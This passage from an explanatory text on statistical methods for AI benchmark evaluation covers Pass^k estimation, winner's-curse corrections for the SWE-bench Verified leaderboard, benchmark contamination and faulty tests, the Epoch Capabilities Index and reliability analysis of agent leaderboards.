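where S is the standard deviation of the differences between human labels and translated scores. Suppose the human labels alone have a standard deviation of 0.3. With n = 40 and N = 186, their average has a 95% interval of about ±0.085. If the translated scores reduce S to 0.2, the interval narrows to ±0.057.

Emmenegger and colleagues report that sharing labels across tasks gave the narrowest intervals in the study, though they plot the widths and give no overall percentage. Existing methods already multiply the automatic scores by the factor that minimises the variance. The researchers prove that, in large samples, a translation learned from other tasks improves on these methods only if the relationship between automatic and human scores is curved. With 40 labels, however, estimating that factor made the intervals too narrow, so they left it out of the human study. Some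 of the reported gain may therefore come from simple rescaling.

The intervals are valid for a task chosen in advance. Someone who picks the largest of the 72 estimates still faces the winner's curse. Emmenegger and colleagues note that one can combine their method with shrinkage, but the method then loses some of its guarantees.

### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

Evaluators face the same shortage of data when they run one fixed system several times on each task. A company might run an agent only five times per task but want to know how often it would succeed 60 times in a row, a measure called Pass^k with k = 60.

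The obvious method of raising each task's observed success rate to the 60th power and averaging over tasks overestimates reliability. If a model's true success rate on a task is 90%, it will succeed in all five attempts 59% of the time. The method then estimates a 100% chance of 60 successes in 60 attempts, when the true chance is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate the distribution of success rates across tasks instead. As in HiBayES, each task has its own success rate, but here the rates come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, or from a mixture of up to four of them. For a single beta distribution with parameters α and β,

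Pass^k = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

With α = 4 and β = 1, the average success rate is 80%, and the product simplifies to 4/(4 + k). The true Pass^60 is then 4/64, or about 6%. With five attempts per task, the obvious method would give about 44%, the share of tasks with five successes.

Tironi and colleagues tested the method on 104 combinations of a language model and a benchmark, each with 80 recorded attempts per task. They used five attempts to predict results for k = 60 and compared the predictions with estimates from all 80. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over Pass^60 and a second measure. The second measure is the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 60.

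| Dataset | Tasks | Observed success rates | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (competition mathematics) | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Math (competition mathematics) | 30–53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

The error fell by 56% to 90%. It fell most on the dataset with the most tasks, but the language models and difficulty also differed between datasets. A single beta distribution was enough in every GPQA fit. When k is no larger than the number of attempts, counting the groups of k recorded attempts that all succeeded gives an unbiased estimate. This estimate was more accurate than the mixture in all six comparisons, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it for these values of k.

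Beyond that point, the answer depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Five attempts per task are enough to estimate the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ⁵, but Pass^60 is the average of θ⁶⁰, which depends almost entirely on tasks with success rates very close to 1. Five attempts can't distinguish a success rate of 97% from one of 99.9%, although the chances of succeeding on all 60 attempts are about 16% and 94% respectively. The estimate therefore relies on the assumed beta curve for that part of the distribution.

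On AIME 2025, a mathematics benchmark with 30 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the 80-attempt result for all 20 language models. This is a lenient check because the intervals are 25 to 30 points wide to allow for a different choice of tasks, while the 80-attempt results come from the same 30 tasks.

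## The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard: how much of the top score is luck

A leaderboard compares many systems on the same tasks, whereas the topic scores in the previous case all belonged to one language model. Readers look mainly at the top entry. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known test of software repair with a leaderboard. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Each system is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and instructions. The system gets the issue and the code and has to write a fix, which counts only if it passes tests that the system never sees.

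*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a February 2026 snapshot of this leaderboard, in which two of the 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2% of the tasks solved. The standard error of such a score is about 1.8 percentage points, but all systems faced the same tasks, so part of their luck is shared and doesn't affect the ranking. The paper's method for estimating the winner's curse accounts for this shared luck and needs no prior.

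### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

A bootstrap imitates repeated measurement by drawing new samples from the data at hand. The m-out-of-N version draws samples of m tasks from a benchmark that has N, with m smaller than N:

1. Put the results in a table with one row per task and one column per system.
2. Draw m rows at random with replacement. Each row keeps the results of all 173 systems on that task, so the shared luck stays in the data.
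3. Score all the systems on these m tasks and rank them again.
4. Take the system that now comes first and subtract its score on all N tasks from its score on the m tasks.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply the average by √(m/N).

In a resample, the full benchmark stands in for the whole population of tasks, so we know the winner's "true" score and can directly measure how far its resampled score exceeds it. The last multiplication corrects for the extra noise in scores on fewer tasks. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 268 tasks for N = 500, so the multiplier is √(268/500) ≈ 0.73. The winner's average excess in the resamples was about 1.5 pp, which rescales to 1.12 pp. The same steps give adjustments for second place, third place and so on.

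### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near ties

The ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark has. It underestimates the winner's curse when systems are equally good, because it treats the observed gap between their scores as real.

Take two equally good systems, and let s be the standard error of the difference between their scores. The winner's score is too high by 0.40s on average. Now suppose the observed gap is D. The bootstrap estimate of the overstatement works out as

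s · φ(√(m/N) · D/s)

where φ is the standard normal density. This equals the correct 0.40s only if D is zero. But D is itself noise with standard deviation s, and averaging over it gives

0.40s / √(1 + m/N)

With m = N, the ordinary bootstrap recovers 1/√2, or 71%, of the bias. Adding tasks doesn't raise this share, because the observed gap and the resampling noise shrink together. With N = 500, the share rises to 81% when m = 268 and to 96% when m = 41.

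Simulations by Xu and colleagues agree with this calculation. They gave two systems true success rates of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The winner's score was too high by about 1.2 percentage points, and the correction removed 82% of that excess with m = 268 and 96% with m = 41.

When the gap between systems is real, small resamples cause the opposite problem, overcorrection, because they are noisy enough to hide the gap. With true rates of 50% and 60%, the better system nearly always wins and the actual bias is below 0.01 pp. The bootstrap still subtracted 0.18 pp with m = 268 and 0.82 pp with m = 41.

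Xu and colleagues prove that the method removes the main part of the bias as N grows, if systems fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups. The proof also requires m/N to approach zero, which happens extremely slowly when m = N^0.9. The ratio is 0.54 for 500 tasks and would fall to 0.1 only with ten billion tasks. The simulations are therefore a better guide than the theorem to how the method performs on real leaderboards.

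The choice of m also affects the answer for SWE-bench Verified:

| Tasks per resample | 12 | 41 | 144 | 268 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated overstatement for first place, in pp | 1.91 | 1.77 | 1.34 | 1.12 |

Xu and colleagues fixed m before looking at the results. On every benchmark in the study, their choice gave the smallest adjustment of the six they tried. In their simulations with closely spaced systems, all six choices had about the same average accuracy across the whole leaderboard. A reasonable estimate is that the first-place score is overstated by 1 to 2 points.

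### Adjusted scores and rank intervals

The two leaders have the same score, so Xu and colleagues average the adjustments for first and second place. This lowers both scores by 0.90 pp, to 78.3%. Without the averaging, whichever leader was listed first would have dropped to 78.1%, just below the third system's adjusted score.

| Observed rank | Score | Adjustment | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
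| 1–2 (tied) | 79.2% | 0.90 pp | 1 to 6 |
| 3 | 78.8% | 0.60 pp | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | 77.4% | 0.69 pp | 2 to 13 |
| 5–7 (tied) | 76.8% | 0.63 pp | 3 to 15 or 16 |

Xu and colleagues compute the rank intervals from the same resamples. They record how often each system gets each rank, then drop the 10% of resamples at each end of its range. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples and the third system in 26.4%, so the order among these three is close to arbitrary.

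To form tiers, Xu and colleagues go down the leaderboard and keep adding systems as long as all the rank intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The top tier contains 13 systems, whose intervals all include rank 6. Requiring a shared rank prevents a chain in which each system's interval overlaps with the next one's but the first and last intervals don't overlap.

The top-tier count of 13 depends heavily on the settings. With 95% intervals the top tier has 24 systems, and with 99% intervals it has 29. When Xu and colleagues let all tasks from the same software project vary together, the adjustment for first place hardly changed (1.16 pp), but the top tier shrank to 4 systems. That version uses the noise level for the full benchmark rather than for 268 tasks, which probably explains part of the change. The standard intervals show how ranks would vary on a benchmark about half the size,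 so they are wider than they would be for 500 tasks.

Ordinary bootstrap rank intervals also don't guarantee coverage. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) compares them with intervals designed to control the chance of any error across the leaderboard. The bootstrap intervals were generally narrower, but in most of the simulated settings they contained the true ranks less often than their stated confidence level implies.

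### Small records

In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 percentage points. Xu and colleagues estimate that the current leaders' scores are overstated by 0.90 percentage points. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than that.

This comparison is suggestive, but it applies a bias estimated in 2026 to earlier records, set when there were fewer systems. The old record was also a selected score, so some of the bias cancels in the difference between records. A paired comparison is more direct. An increase of 0.8 pp is 4 of the 500 tasks. If the new and old systems disagree on 50 tasks, the new one solved 27 of them and the old one 23. The standard error of the difference is √50/500, or 1.4 pp, so a lead of this size could easily be chance.

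Other leaderboards have the same difficulty. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether a paired test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting each observed difference. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the test fell short of that for 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbours in the top ten, and for 6 of the 9 once it accounted for correlation between questions on the same subject.

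### Thirteen other benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks in all. Five of them show the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Adjustment | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 pp | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 pp | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 pp | 13 |
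| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.87 pp | 4 |
| WildBench, judged answers to user prompts | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 pp | 2 |

The adjustment exceeded 1 pp on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and 12 had more than one system in the top tier. The number of tasks matters more here than the number of systems, which fits how slowly the expected maximum grows with the number of candidates. Seven systems on 50 airline tasks produced over three times the adjustment of 173 systems on 500 software tasks. When the systems are equally good, the bias is proportional to the standard error, so SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the overstatement of the top score to 0.5 pp.

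### The held-out check

To test the correction on real data, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark into two halves, ranked the systems on one half and scored them on the other. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark.

Correction reduced the size of the winner's mean error from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points on average across the 14 benchmarks, and from 1.96 to 0.18 points on SWE-bench Verified. These errors are larger than those of the full leaderboards because halving the number of tasks makes the bias about 1.4 times as large.

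The correction reduced the winner's mean error on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. It increased the error on the telecom part of Tau2 and on the pooled LiveBench tasks, where the mean error went from 0.24 pp too high to 0.61 pp too low. Both have a leader well ahead of the rest, and the method also overcorrected in the two-system simulations when this was true. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, where each half had only 25 tasks, the method removed too little and left 3.22 pp of the 7.83 pp error.

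### Four corrections compared

The same study compares the m-out-of-N bootstrap with the ordinary bootstrap, empirical Bayes and a correction from sample splitting. Comparing them requires true scores, so Xu and colleagues simulated 100 benchmarks that resemble SWE-bench Verified. For each of the 173 simulated systems, the logit of the success rate on a task was the sum of a term for the system's ability and a term for the task's difficulty. The simulated benchmarks had 472 tasks because the fit excluded 28 real tasks that either every system or no system had solved.

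The empirical Bayes method assumes that the systems' true success rates come from a beta distribution, fits its two parameters a and b to all 173 scores, and estimates a system that solved x of N tasks by its posterior mean:

(x + a)/(N + a + b)

The sample-splitting correction repeats the held-out check within each simulated benchmark. It averages the winner's error over 200 splits, multiplies that average by √(1/2) because each half is smaller than the full benchmark, and subtracts the result from the full benchmark's top score.

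The table gives the results for first place in percentage points. The random error is what remains of the root-mean-square error after removing the average bias, and can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Correction | Average amount subtracted | Remaining bias | Root-mean-square error | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.41 | 1.97 | 1.38 |
| Beta-binomial empirical Bayes | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.75 | 1.36 |
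| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Sample splitting | 1.35 | 0.06 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Sample splitting leaves the least bias, but the m-out-of-N bootstrap has the smallest root-mean-square error. The amount sample splitting subtracts varies more from one benchmark to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.49 pp, compared with 0.29 pp for the m-out-of-N bootstrap. Even the ordinary bootstrap has a slightly smaller root-mean-square error than sample splitting. For first place, empirical Bayes is the worst of the four methods on both bias and root-mean-square error, but for second place its root-mean-square error equals that of the m-out-of-N bootstrap, at 1.74 pp.

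The choice between the methods matters less for a single leaderboard than the differences in bias suggest, because all of them leave a typical error of more than 1.5 percentage points, most of it random. Bias matters more when someone averages top scores over many leaderboards, because averaging doesn't remove it.

The last column also shows that the bootstrap corrections increase random error even as they remove bias, a weakness that Xu and colleagues do not discuss. The two-system formula suggests why. When two systems are equally good, a winner that leads by D has a score that is too high by D/2 on average, so a bigger lead calls for a bigger correction. But the bootstrap estimate gets smaller as D grows, so it is about right on average but tends to be wrong in individual cases. Shrinkage correctly subtracts more from higher scores and has the lowest random error in the table, but in this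 comparison it subtracts far too little.

### Why one wide prior hardly moves the top

Earlier sections showed that posterior means need no further correction for selection if the prior is right, so a remaining bias of 1.10 pp means that this prior was wrong. Xu and colleagues do not explain why. The explanation below is an inference from published leaderboard figures.

A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as adding a + b imaginary tasks to every system's record, a of them solved. A wider prior adds fewer imaginary tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified vary widely. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an analysis of 134 submissions, reports that they solved between 2 and 396 of the 500 tasks. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) gives a median of 46.6% for a somewhat earlier set.

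Suppose, then, that the prior has a mean of 46.6% and a standard deviation of 20 pp. For a beta distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ,

a + b = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1

which is 0.466 × 0.534/0.04 − 1, or about 5.2. Five imaginary tasks hardly matter next to 500 real ones. A leader with 396 solved tasks gets an estimate of (396 + 2.4)/505.2, or 78.9%, only 0.3 pp below its raw score. That is almost exactly the average correction in the simulation.

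The prior is this wide because the leaderboard includes weak systems from early 2024. Those systems provide almost no information about how much the leading systems of 2026 differ from each other, which determines the size of the winner's curse. The normal prior failed in a similar way in Microsoft's online experiments.

A better prior would describe systems comparable to the leaders. If their true scores averaged 75%, the estimate for a raw score of 79.2% would depend on their spread as follows:

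| Assumed spread of comparable systems | 5 pp | 3 pp | 2 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary tasks | 74 | 207 | 468 |
| Estimate for the leader | 78.7% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Amount subtracted | 0.5 pp | 1.2 pp | 2.0 pp |

A spread of 3 pp would give about the same correction as the bootstrap. But the analyst can't estimate this spread by fitting a prior to the 13 systems in the top tier, because they were selected by their scores. Doing so would be the same mistake as moving a batter into a group of good hitters because of his lucky start.

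The comparison group has to be based on information available before the scores, such as the underlying language model, the release date, the type of scaffold and the number of attempts per task. A regression could use these to predict each system's score, and the actual score could then be shrunk towards the prediction, as in the previous case. This is difficult with the leaderboard because, according to SWE-bench, it includes everything from simple agent loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* also criticizes the leaderboard for not recording in machine-readable form what it compares.

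Scores can vary a good deal even among systems that use the same language model. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists three systems from 2024 that used GPT-4o and scored 24.0%, 27.0% and 32.6%. Their standard deviation is 4.4 pp, and noise explains only a small part of it. Three systems are too few to estimate this spread reliably, but a spread of around 4 pp would make the correction in the example above less than 1 pp.

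A better prior would also need a better model of the noise. The beta-binomial method treats each system's errors as independent, although an easy set of tasks raises all the scores together. This makes little difference with a wide prior, but with a narrow one the method would subtract too much, because it would correct for shared luck as if that luck had helped the leader win. A hierarchical model with a difficulty for each task could separate shared luck from luck specific to one system. Xu and colleagues say that their comparison concerns one particular version of empirical Bayes, so it is not evidence that shrinkage in general performs worse than the bootstrap.

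### Confidence sets for the best system

An adjusted score doesn't show whether the top system is really the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines this using data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the reported winner was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time across the six tasks.

Their remedy, multiple comparisons with the best, returns a set of systems instead of a single winner. Roughly, a system stays in the set unless another system leads it by more than a margin d. No system has a higher true score than the best system, b, so any observed lead over b comes from noise. If one chooses d so that the noise in all the score differences from b stays below d in 95% of samples, then b stays in the set at least 95% of the time. Resampling whole prompts gives the distribution of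 this noise, which determines d.

The resulting sets reached their 95% target but contained between 8 and 35 models. A rough calculation suggests that SWE-bench Verified would also have a large set. With a standard error of 1.4 pp for each difference and a Bonferroni correction for 172 rivals, the margin d is about 4.9 pp, so every system above roughly 74% would remain a candidate. Allowing for correlations between the differences would reduce the margin.

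*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) uses a different method, which usually produced smaller sets than a standard correction for all the comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, it narrowed one ranking to a single best model. Ordering models across a whole leaderboard is easier than ordering the leaders. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops rankings that stay valid however often one checks them as results come in. After half of a benchmark, its method could confirm between 26% and 86% of the true pairwise orderings among 395 models, but at most half of those among models selected for being close.

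Failing to pick the best system may lower performance very little. In the simulation with success rates of 50% and 50.5%, the worse system won 43% of the time, yet the winner's true rate averaged only 0.2 percentage points below the better system's. A company that wants a good system can accept this, but the mistake matters more when somebody claims a record.

### Faulty tests and memorised answers

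On 23 February 2026, four days before the leaderboard snapshot, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, neither related to sampling noise.

Many SWE-bench Verified tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Some tests require details that are not in the issue, such as a function with a particular name. Others check for features that belong to a different issue. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked difficult tasks for the audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the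 benchmark "Flawed", cites an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

These faults affect the leading systems most. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 117 of the 500 tasks as having tests that may require more than the issue specifies. It flags 13% of tasks that should take under 15 minutes and 58% of those that should take over an hour. Its solution rates for the top 30 submissions imply that an average system in that group fails about 129 tasks, and that about 81 of these failures (63%) are on flagged tasks. Some flagged tasks are also hard, so faulty tests don't explain all of these failures, but they make it doubtful that a difference of a few tasks near the top reflects skill.

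OpenAI's other reason is that models have seen the answers in training, since both the issues and their solutions are public. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the issue for some tasks. Having seen the answers also helps models pass faulty tests. One task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter of that name.

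Statistical corrections can't fix either problem, because both change the true value θ and not just the noise around it. A faulty test rejects the same correct solution every time a bootstrap draws that task. If memorised fixes add 3 pp to a system's score, it will keep that advantage in nearly every resample. Holding out part of the benchmark doesn't help, because both parts contain public tasks with public answers. Shrinkage could even worsen the estimate for a system that hasn't memorised fixes, by pulling it towards an average that memorisation has raised. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that developers who repeatedly adapt their systems to the same tasks introduce a further bias.

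OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for now. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

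## One score from many benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index and agent leaderboards

SWE-bench Verified measures one kind of work. To compare language models more generally, an evaluator has to combine several benchmarks, but few models have taken the same ones. Averaging the percentages then rewards models for taking easy tests:

| | Easy benchmark | Shared benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of tests taken |
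|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | not tested | 65% |
| Model B | not tested | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Model A's average is 25 points higher, although B did better on the only benchmark that both models took.

### Linking models through a shared benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the index, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope a_b:

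logit(expected score) = a_b (C_m − D_b)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. With a slope of 1, the expected score rises from 12% when capability is 2 units below the difficulty to 88% when it is 2 units above. Epoch AI notes that models saturate a steeper benchmark sooner because it covers a narrower range of capability.

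In the toy example, let all slopes be 1 and set the shared benchmark's difficulty to 0. Then C_A = logit(0.4) = −0.41 and C_B = logit(0.6) = 0.41, so B is ahead by 0.81. A's 90% implies a difficulty of −2.60 for the easy benchmark, and B's 20% implies 1.79 for the hard one. For the missing scores, the model predicts 10% for A on the hard benchmark and 95% for B on the easy one. Over all three benchmarks, A would average 47% and B 58%, which reverses the original order.

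The comparison between A and B depends entirely on the benchmark they share. We can use A's score on the easy benchmark only to estimate how hard that benchmark is, and the same is true of B's score on the hard one. If the shared benchmark has 100 questions, the gap of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.29, and testing A on a thousand more easy questions would not reduce it. The example also assumes that we know the slopes, which four scores are too few to estimate. The real index needs many models with overlapping tests.

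### Fitting the index

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty on large parameter values. The penalty works like a normal prior centred on zero, and it affects a model with few results more than one with many. Without it, a model that scored 100% on every benchmark would have an infinite estimated capability.

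This is shrinkage, but Ho and colleagues fixed the penalty strength at 0.1 in advance, whereas empirical Bayes would estimate it from the data. They also dropped models with three or fewer benchmark results. When they required less overlap, more models got surprisingly high or low capability estimates, as expected when estimates are noisier.

The inputs still contain some noise and bias. The fit uses each benchmark's average score without accounting for the number of questions behind it, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding information. When a model had several scores on one benchmark from different evaluation settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which introduces a small winner's curse before the fitting.

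The equation does not determine the zero point or the unit of capability, because shifting or rescaling capabilities and difficulties together doesn't change any prediction. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress.

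### Error bars and revised scores

Ho and colleagues calculated error bars by changing one model's capability until the fitting error rose by 5%. They did not state what coverage these bars have. If the 1,324 errors were independent and normal, a rise of about 0.3% would mark the edge of a 95% interval for one parameter with the others held fixed, so the published bars are much wider than such an interval. But they don't directly measure how the index would change with different benchmarks. To check this for the overall trend, Ho and colleagues refitted the statistical model 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out. The estimated yearly improvement had a median of 0.54 and a 95% range from 0.43 to 0.64.

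Epoch AI has since changed the method, and its *Methodology* page describes a Bayesian version of the index. Its *Domain-specific ECI* page describes separate indexes for particular domains, with intervals that combine two sources of uncertainty. To compute these intervals, Epoch typically draws 1,000 plausible sets of benchmark difficulties and slopes from the posterior, refits each model's capability on 10,000 bootstrap samples in total, and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles.

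Because all the parameters depend on each other, a new result can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Suppose a third model scores 90% on the toy example's easy benchmark, matching A, and 20% on the hard one, matching B. This suggests that A and B are equally capable. With slopes of 1 and least squares on the logit scale, this indirect comparison gets half the weight of the direct one because it involves four scores instead of two. The estimated gap between A and B falls from 0.81 to 0.54.

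Most models in the real index have more links than this, so one result should matter less. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, such revisions may shift scores slightly. The public scale also hides some of the movement. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150, and plans to keep these values as it adds benchmarks. If new data made GPT-5 look weaker, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would change.

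### The beta-binomial model for task averages

Averages can mislead even when two models take exactly the same tests, because a small test adds much more noise than a large one. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose a hierarchical model for this case. If model i answers Y_ij of the N_j questions in task j correctly,

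Y_ij ~ Binomial(N_j, θ_ij)

θ_ij ~ Beta(α_i, β_i)

The parameters α_i and β_i have their own priors. As on the SWE-bench leaderboard, the beta prior works like α_i + β_i imaginary questions. Here it adds them to every task, so partial pooling pulls the estimates for small tasks most strongly towards the model's typical accuracy.

Their example compares two models on three tasks:

| | Task 1 (200 questions) | Task 2 (10,000) | Task 3 (20,000) |
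|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct answers | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Model B, correct answers | 115 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| True accuracy of A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True accuracy of B | 52.5% | 50% | 50% |

Model B is truly better than model A by 0.8 percentage points on average. A bootstrap interval for A's average minus B's runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points. Longjohn and colleagues say that because this interval includes zero, it leads to the wrong conclusion that the models do not differ. The hierarchical model's interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3 points, entirely below zero, which correctly indicates that B is better.

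However, this result comes from the priors. Longjohn and colleagues gave each model about 4,000 imaginary questions per task, with accuracy set to 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so the analysis assumed from the start that B was better. If both models get a prior accuracy of 50%, a normal approximation gives an interval from about −1.0 to 0.7 points, which includes zero again. Swapping the two original priors gives an interval from about 0.2 to 1.9 points, and the analysis wrongly prefers A.

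The bootstrap interval also contains the true difference of −0.8 points, so it was less wrong than the example suggests. Like the interval in the biology trial, it leaves the question open. The 200 questions in task 1 contribute 97% of the variance that determines its width, so the obvious remedy is to add questions to that task. A hierarchical model can help when there are enough tasks to estimate α and β, but a fair comparison needs the same prior for both models.

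### What makes up an agent's score

Scores on agent benchmarks also vary with the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied nine benchmarks from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The data contain 29,923 runs by 54 models with 13 scaffolds on 1,117 tasks, which range from web browsing to airline customer service. A language model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.

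Their method, generalizability theory, comes from educational and psychological measurement. It treats the log odds of solving a task as a sum of effects for the benchmark, task, model and scaffold, plus interactions. The interactions cover cases such as a model that is unusually good at customer service or one that works unusually well with a certain scaffold. A hierarchical statistical model estimates how much each kind of effect varies.

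Benchmarks and tasks have the largest effects, with standard deviations of 2.45 and 2.41 in log odds, compared with 0.78 for models. Like the shared luck on SWE-bench Verified, these effects cancel out when all models take the same tasks with the same scaffold, but not when models take different benchmarks. A benchmark that is easier by one standard deviation would raise a score from 50% to 92%, which could easily hide the difference between two models, so a plain average over different tests is unreliable.

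For ranking models, these components matter:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52–1.07 |
| Model × benchmark | 0.52 | 0.12–0.80 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.36 | 0.05–0.61 |
| Model × benchmark × scaffold | 0.55 | 0.24–0.79 |
| Model × task | 0.88 | 0.75–1.01 |
| Everything else in a single run | 1.81 | fixed by the logistic model |

Write V for the square of each standard deviation, with M for model, B for benchmark, S for scaffold and T for task. Suppose every model attempts t tasks on each of b benchmarks with each of s scaffolds. The reliability of the ranking is then

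R = V_M / [V_M + V_BM/b + V_MS/s + V_BMS/(bs) + V_TM/(bt) + V_rest/(bts)]

R is the data weight again, with V_M as the squared true spread and the other terms as the error variance. With R = 0.45, we should expect a model that measures 1 log-odds unit above average to be only 0.45 units above average on new benchmarks with new scaffolds.

### Where to spend the next run

The number of tasks t appears only in the last two terms of the formula. More tasks can make those two terms as small as one likes, but the other error terms stay the same. Putting the estimated components into the formula gives approximate results for different designs:

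| Benchmarks | Tasks per benchmark | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 1 | 108 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1,080 | 1 | 1,080 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 36 | 3 | 108 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 108 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 | 0.82 |

Spreading the original 108 runs over nine benchmarks improves the ranking a lot, while running ten times as many tasks on one benchmark hardly improves it. Hardy and colleagues' own projection, which accounts for uncertainty in the components, rises from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for nine with the same total number of tasks. The gain from more scaffolds is less certain, because the model × scaffold component could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly as large as the differences between models.

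Separate fits for each benchmark show the same limit:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

All nine benchmarks reliably rank systems, each consisting of one model with one scaffold. That ranking is useful to a company that will deploy a system exactly as tested, because the scaffold's contribution is part of what the company wants to measure. The benchmarks are much less reliable at ranking the underlying models, and unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of those model rankings by at most 0.10. Online-Mind2Web has one of the longest task lists but the least reliable model ranking. These estimates are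 rough because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to decide what they want to rank before adding anything. Someone comparing models should run them with several scaffolds and on a range of benchmarks. Estimating the ceiling in the last column is also worthwhile before paying for more tasks. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of about 0.71.

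Sampling fewer tasks per benchmark is riskier for someone who only wants the top model. When Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but the full ranking's top model came first in only 83% of the draws. With 30 tasks per benchmark, it came first in 99%. These figures measure agreement with the full leaderboard, which can itself be wrong about the best model.

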